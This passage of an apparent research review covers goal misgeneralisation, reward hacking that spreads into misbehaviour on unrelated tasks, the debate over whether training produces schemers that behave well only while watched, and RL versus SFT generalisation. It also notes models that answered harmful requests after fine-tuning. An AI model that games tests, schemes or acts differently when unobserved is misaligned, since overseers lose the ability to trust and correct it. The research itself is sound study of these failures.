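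Yang and colleagues varied how often the cue appeared with the search tool in training and found an apparent threshold. The instruction about tags still increased searching on DeepMath by 11.7 points at 80%, but had no effect at 70%.

Cues for the other tool, Python, had much less effect. The researchers added signs of programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems and tested the model on factual questions. It used Python only slightly more, or no more, than models trained without the cue. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never learned the maths task. During the 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

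Programming cues could also be weaker than search cues, so the researchers swapped the two. Search cues on maths problems still produced no shortcut to Python, which fits the competence explanation. Programming cues on factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning matters too. The evidence on competence is thin because it comes from one tool that the model learned to use well and one that it didn't. Each condition had a single random seed.

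A further change to the reward removed the effect. Training subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. The cues then changed the rate of searching by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy didn't fall. Unlike a penalty on a list of suspected shortcuts, this penalty can be used without knowing the cue. But the judge must be able to tell when a search is necessary, which is easier for a maths problem than for many practical tasks.

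These models had learned a wrong reason to use a tool, and a reward for correct answers alone can leave that reason in place. They still solved many of the maths problems, so it would be an exaggeration to say they pursued a wrong goal.

### When cheating spreads

A policy is reward hacking when it earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward. For example, a coding model might make the tests pass without solving the problem. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this isn't goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is badly specified and the model scores well on it. But what a model learns from hacking can generalise beyond the flawed task.

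In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that these models then also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. In their own study, they test whether this also happens outside Anthropic's environments.

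The spread resembles what happened to o3-mini when OpenAI's researchers deliberately rewarded it for wrong answers, although the reward in Anthropic's environments was meant to teach good coding. Successful hacks fit both "pass these tests by any means" and "cheat when it pays", and only situations outside the flawed task can distinguish these two goals. A flaw in one reward can therefore affect behaviour even where the reward has no flaw.

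### Training where the agent loses most

A 2% share of informative levels was enough in CoinRun, but designers may not know which levels are informative or how many they need. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a training objective that searches for such levels. Let *V*(π; θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ, where the return is the total reward with later rewards discounted. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for that level:

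$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the regret in whichever levels make it largest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy reduces reward. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere might earn 0 in these levels and 1 in the others. Its average return would be 0.99, so ordinary training could raise it by at most 0.01. But its largest regret would be 1, the worst possible value, so minimax-regret training would concentrate on the levels where the agent fails.

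Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both claims. Since real training is never perfect, they assume that it finds some policy within a small distance ε of the optimum. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and suppose that some proxy-seeking policy has a loss greater than *C* on every distinguishing level. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, then ordinary training could produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than β*C* short of the best possible return there. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

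With minimax regret, every policy within ε of the optimum also comes within ε of the best return in deployment, for any mixture of the levels. A policy that can tell which level it is in could play every level optimally, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mixture of them. The inductive bias no longer matters, because a proxy-seeking policy that loses more than ε does not count as a solution.

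Minimising worst-case regret resembles group-robust training, which minimises the loss of the worst group, but it needs no group labels. An adversary that maximises regret also has an advantage over one that minimises return. In a maze with no route to the cheese, every policy gets zero return, so an adversary that minimises return could keep choosing such mazes without teaching the agent anything. Regret in these mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret would avoid them.

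The guarantee requires that designers can train on levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, and that the reward is correct on those levels. Designers don't have to identify these levels beforehand, but the conditions may still be hard to meet. If pursuing the proxy earns as much reward as pursuing the intended goal on every level available before deployment, designers can't tell from regret which goal the agent has learned.

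The researchers tested the idea in three grid games with generated levels. They recorded roughly what share of distinguishing levels ordinary training needed before agents generalised correctly:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

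The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In two of these games it would have been too little.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two existing algorithms that look for levels with high regret. One, a form of prioritised level replay, samples levels from the training distribution and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits the levels it has kept. In the corner game, agents trained with either algorithm generalised correctly when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL had access to the exact regret, its agents generalised correctly in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

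Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which a program could compute for these small mazes but not for most real tasks. The practical alternative was to estimate regret using the highest return the agent had achieved in each level. In keys and chests, the agent rarely got a high return by chance in levels with many keys and few chests, so the estimated regret was too low in the levels that mattered. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

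Rare levels cause another problem, because an adversary can't replay a level it has never sampled. As the share of distinguishing levels fell, most versions of the algorithms eventually failed too. When the share was zero, ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. So the edits that designers allow can matter as much as the objective.

### Does simplicity favour the intended goal?

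The disagreement over inductive bias is partly about what to expect from more capable systems. One side holds that a preference for simple solutions helps an agent's competence more than its values. Nearly every task rewards accurate predictions and good plans, so even a badly designed environment tends to make an agent more capable. But an agent can learn people's values only from rewards that depend on those values, and if these rewards contain systematic errors, the highest-scoring goal isn't the intended one.

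An agent can also correct its own errors of competence. If it miscalculates the load on a shelf, it finds out when the shelf falls, and it has a reason to fix the mistake whatever its goal. An agent with a slightly wrong goal gets no such feedback, because everything is going well by the standard of that goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues similarly worry that training will settle on a simplistic version of human values.

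Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to a related argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any aim, while an honest system needs fairly specific ones, so there are "more" schemers that score well, and training will probably produce one.

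They respond with a parallel argument about addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 of these problems could fit all of them and give any answers to the rest, so the number of functions that fit has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions are useless on new problems, yet trained networks solve new problems correctly. Counting the functions therefore predicts the wrong result, because training doesn't choose among them with equal probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same objection to the equal weights in the no-free-lunch theorem.

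Belrose and Pope also doubt arguments that schemers are simpler. "Simple" can mean several things, and scheming looks complicated when measured by frequency, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In replies to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defenders of counting arguments say they never meant to give every goal equal weight. If each goal's weight is proportional to its simplicity, the argument no longer predicts that networks fail at addition. The defenders think most of the weight still falls on goals that people wouldn't want. Critics answer that the conclusion then depends entirely on how the goals are weighted, not on how many there are.

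*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a position in between. It treats counting possible goals as some evidence about which goal an agent will learn, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works. The share of bad goals depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Similarly, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how the chord is chosen. In the discussion below the post, an opponent argues that nearly every reasonable way of dividing up goals gives the friendly ones a tiny share. The author replies that the same reasoning would imply that animals smarter than mice shouldn't have legs, since most conceivable bodies have none.

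The experiments are evidence against giving equal weight to every goal that fits the training data. Even with 2% of the coins moved, countless strange goals would fit every CoinRun training level but lead an agent to ignore coins in new places. Yet the agents mostly learned to get the coin, and when they learned a wrong goal, it was a recognisable one, such as a direction, a corner or a colour.

But rejecting equal weights doesn't show that the agent will learn the intended goal. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want, which seems right for addition and for new levels from the same generator. But when the coin was always at the end of the level, the same kind of bias led the CoinRun agent to learn "run right". Belrose and Pope argue that a system only has to behave correctly in the situations it is likely to encounter,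 and by that standard the agent works correctly as long as the coin stays at the end. So the practical disagreement is about how well designers can foresee those situations.

The CoinRun results give only limited support to the view that competence generalises further than goals. The agents kept their skills but did not pursue the coin when Langosco and colleagues moved it. However, the enemies, obstacles and physics stayed much as they had been in training, so the agents' skills were barely tested in new conditions. A fair comparison would change both the coin's position and the conditions that test those skills. The agents also had no way to notice and correct their mistakes after training, an ability that is central to the argument for this view.

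The CoinRun policy tended to move right, while its value function assigned high value to the wall, so no single goal inside the agent explained both. This result fits Belrose and Pope's view that a goal is a description of behaviour better than the view that it is a separate component that training fills in.

None of these games captures scheming. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was during training, so it would be rewarded on every distinguishing level. Minimax-regret training would have no regret to reduce unless it could create levels that the agent couldn't tell apart from deployment.

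## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Networks can learn shortcuts from rewards, as in CoinRun, or from labels, as in Waterbirds. A common view among people who train language models, however, is that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises. The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), and researchers have since disputed how much of the difference is due to the algorithm.

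### Face cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues used two tasks, each in a text version and a version with images. In GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states which rule applies. In V-IRL, the model follows instructions to navigate real streets, choosing between compass directions such as "north" in training and relative directions such as "left" in the test.

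The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, on each task. They then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation. The table gives the results under the changed rules, as the percentage of games solved for GeneralPoints and of correct steps for V-IRL:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
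| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

In every row, SFT lost more than RL gained, so these results mostly show SFT destroying an ability the model already had. RL gained more when the images changed rather than the rules. After training on black suits, success on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on routes in New York, success in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

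In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL needed some SFT first. Without it, every run failed because the model's answers were so long and unstructured that the program couldn't extract a solution to reward. But when they started RL from a checkpoint overtrained with SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and RL couldn't restore its performance under the new one.

In this study, RL training also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. With the same amount of computation, allowing ten rounds of checking instead of one raised the improvement under the new card rule from 0.48 to 5.99 points. RL and supervised fine-tuning therefore differed in more than their loss functions.

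### An instruction that never changes

If every training prompt says that face cards count as 10, "use the values in the prompt" and "count every face card as 10" fit the data equally well. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SFT teaches the second rule, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves up, down, left and right, but some test prompts renamed them, for example using "A" for up.

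After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none with renamed moves. The researchers then built a fake environment in which the prompt gave new names for the moves but the program accepted only the old ones. The model succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could still play Sokoban but ignored the instructions. A Llama model behaved the same way in the card game, though Qwen didn't.

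The researchers tried two changes to the training data. They varied the instructions, using random words for the moves and several values for the face cards, and they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. Success rates for Qwen in per cent were:

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as letters | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
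| SFT, answers only | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 92 | 9 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 73 | 28 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, both changes | 97 | 40 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 76 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts gave the model examples in which ignoring the instructions led to a wrong answer, much as photographs of cats would for the dog detector. The varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles or with numbers absent from training, but worked reasoning did.

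Chu and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the data, because the RL model learned from its own attempts. Lin and colleagues kept the SFT loss and changed the data and the form of supervision. Their results show that a model trained with the SFT loss doesn't have to memorise, but they are weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL. One reason is that the worked reasoning came from another model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks. Their RL baseline was also poor in places. With Llama, it solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99% for SFT with both changes.

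### Matching the data

Several papers from 2026 control the comparison more tightly or examine one factor at a time, such as the length of training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little outside maths and had become worse on some tests. After eight passes, its accuracy was 55.1% on programming, up from the original model's 37.5%, and 63.3% on graduate-level science, up from 44.1%. Performance on several tests fell and then recovered, so an early check would have missed the improvement.

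Longer training can't make up for bad data, though. SFT on lower-quality solutions reduced the same model's programming accuracy to 20.4%. SFT on the good data had a drawback too, because the model became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues didn't train a model with RL, so their results show when SFT generalises but not whether RL would have done better.

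GRPO also differs from SFT in that it learns nothing from a prompt if all its attempts fail. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, suspected that RL generalises better because it skips these hard prompts. They sorted ImageNet photographs by how often a vision-language model classified them correctly in eight attempts, then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets. Training on photographs it always got wrong raised accuracy on ordinary test images by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic renditions of the same objects by 14.1. Training on photographs it sometimes got right raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the ordinary images and 1.4 on the renditions. The model may have been able to fit the hard photographs only by learning details that didn't carry over to drawings and paintings. The researchers report that SFT without the hard examples generalised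 better than GRPO.

RL also usually trains on more answers than SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem. Its average score on 12 other reasoning tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse. SFT with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, did almost as well as RL. It matched RL when about 98,000 incorrect answers were added, which made the total number of answers the same. The incorrect answers may have helped because an answer can reach the wrong result but still contain useful steps.

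SFT overtook RL when 90% of its training answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one. This shows that SFT can pass on what RL has learned, but not that SFT would have found those answers by itself. Some of the test scores probably also reflect answer format, since one SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, which is far below chance.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, avoided answers from other models. The SFT method in this study, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples answers from the base model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. It used the same prompts and the same checking program as GRPO, and Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses before training. On 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, with 19,200 attempts for each method, the results on new problems were:

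| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 69.6% |
| GRPO | 78.8% |

On a smaller set of 73 prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and sampling again from the current model three times closed about 30% of that gap. On problems harder than those in training, many of GRPO's answers exceeded the length limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion about those harder problems.

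These results come from one small model and one artificial task. The SFT baseline also had a weakness in that its training set included every correct answer, so only 595 of the 7,961 answers were for hard problems, where GRPO improved most. GRPO seems to have made the model more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts, the base model already solved 98% of a sample of 100 problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

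*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared the methods on tasks that require finding the most plausible explanation. GRPO also outperformed SFT here, on all the held-out tasks with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. However, the SFT models were trained to imitate synthetic explanations, so the source of the answers again differed between the methods.

Good data removes much of the gap, but Chaudhry's result suggests that it doesn't always remove all of it. The algorithm's effect is hard to isolate from the data's because an on-policy method generates its own data. To separate the two, researchers need methods that combine on-policy data with an SFT-like loss.

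### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made such a comparison, though they were mainly interested in how much a model forgets. They argue that, of all the ways to solve a new task, on-policy training tends towards those closest to the starting model. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which for two distributions *q* and *p* over possible answers is

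$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a base model gives the answers *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only *b* and *c* are correct. Keeping only the correct answers, in their old proportions, raises the probability of *b* to 0.75 and of *c* to 0.25. This moves the model by 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.92 nats. Imitating a demonstrator who always says *c* moves the base model by ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats.

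No policy that is always correct can be closer than 0.92. If the base model *p* is correct with probability *P*, and *p*₊ is the distribution of its correct answers in their old proportions, then every policy *q* that gives only correct answers satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{P} + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_+)$$

The first term is the same for all of them (here ln 2.5), and the second is zero only if *q* keeps the old proportions. For the demonstrator, the second term is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

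Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy the model can represent. This is an idealisation, because if each answer had its own adjustable score, the first policy-gradient step would raise the score of *b* three times as much as that of *c*, so the proportions would change. But even a policy that always answered *b* would be only 1.20 nats away.

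They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They used many training settings and also tested the models on unrelated tasks. Where RL and SFT models had learned the new task equally well, the RL models had forgotten less, although the reward did not explicitly penalise the divergence.

To study forgetting more closely, the researchers trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any digit with the right parity as a correct answer. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. The researchers then constructed SFT labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the starting network's own answers. Networks trained on these labels forgot less than those trained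 with RL.

Two features of RL could explain why it stays closer. It learns from the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by testing four methods on the science questions:

| | Model's own answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only from correct answers | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Also pushes down wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

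The two methods in the left column behaved alike, and so did the two on the right. For the same accuracy on the new task, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO stayed much closer to the starting model and forgot less than the other two. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the current model's correct answers, so the source of the answers made the difference. The experiment covered only one task, and it doesn't rule out that training on wrong answers helps a model learn the new task itself.

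The theorem is about KL(new ‖ old), but the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(old ‖ new). The difference mattered little in the digit task, where KL(new ‖ old) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

### When the starting model favours the wrong rule

Staying close to the starting model protects what it can already do, but doesn't favour the intended concept. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are now three ways of solving a problem. Method *a* fails, *b* is an overly general rule that happens to work on every training problem, and *c* is the intended rule. The distances are the same as before, so the solution closest to the starting model uses *b* three times out of four. The demonstrator who always uses *c* teaches the intended rule.

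Rewarding correct answers can't distinguish *b* from *c* here, because the final answers are the same. Demonstrations can, but only if they show the method. This may be one reason worked reasoning helped in the card game.

The same argument could explain the results of Chu and colleagues, although they didn't measure this divergence. Their RL model also trained with a single card rule, so it could earn the reward without using the rule in the prompt. If its starting checkpoint still used the prompt to some extent, staying close to that checkpoint would preserve this. The overtrained checkpoint already followed the training rule, and RL didn't change that. Learning from its own answers also didn't prevent o3-mini from becoming misaligned, or a Qwen model from searching the web for maths answers.

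### Copying the previous action

Imitation learning is partway between SFT and RL. A policy learns from recordings of an expert, usually with a supervised loss, but when it acts, its own actions affect what it observes next.

Suppose a recording of a driver contains ten decisions per second, and the driver switches between braking and accelerating every five seconds. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action agrees with the recording 98% of the time. But if this policy stops at a red light, it will keep braking after the light turns green, because its previous action was to brake.

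*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan and colleagues, 2019) identified this general problem, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. Such a policy has a low supervised loss but performs poorly when it acts, according to *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023). In *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), a standard imitation agent that received the previous action as input learned to copy it.

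The method of de Haan and colleagues learns policies for many possible sets of causes, then tries them in the environment to find out which set is right. Ten candidate inputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. A copying policy and a correct one may be hard to tell apart on the recordings, but they soon behave differently when they act. The researchers saw causal confusion in natural settings but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial ones.

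Other remedies need less interaction but more knowledge. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the system's initial state and use the results to decide which inputs the policy should ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influences the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no interaction, because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading input. *GABRIL* (2025) uses explicit regularisation based on where people look while performing the task.

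Collecting people's preferences instead of recordings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward models still relied on the wrong features after training on many comparisons.

### Robots and fragmented data

A robot policy can also ignore its instructions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, and all three consistently reached for a can of Coke instead. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings, which contains both tasks, but in separate datasets from different laboratories.

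The researchers reproduced the failure with a real robot. They fine-tuned π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, on recordings that paired one camera position with one instruction and a second position with another. When they gave the policy the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it carried out the first instruction. The camera position had predicted the right action throughout fine-tuning, so the policy could fit the recordings without using the instruction.

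Xing and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to low variety within each dataset and little overlap between datasets. Let *u* be a relevant factor, such as the instruction, and *v* an irrelevant one, such as the camera position. If two equally large datasets share no values of either factor, and *u* and *v* are independent within each, then the normalised mutual information between them (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if each determines the other) is

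$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where *C* adds up the entropies, in bits, of both factors in both datasets. With one camera position and one instruction per dataset, *C* is zero and the correlation is perfect. With four equally common values of each factor in each dataset, *C* is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33.

Variety alone doesn't remove the shortcut, because each camera position still rules out half of the instructions. Overlap between the two datasets weakens the shortcut further. If they share two of their four camera positions and two of their four instructions, the measure is at most 0.2, and it is zero if they share all of them equally.

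Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a robot simulator. In training, they paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and another range with another set, then swapped the pairings in the test. They report that low variety within each dataset and large differences between the datasets both contributed to the shortcut. For existing collections, they recommend data augmentation that makes each dataset more varied and the datasets more alike. This reduced π₀'s reliance on shortcuts in simulation and on a real robot, but only when they chose the augmentations carefully.
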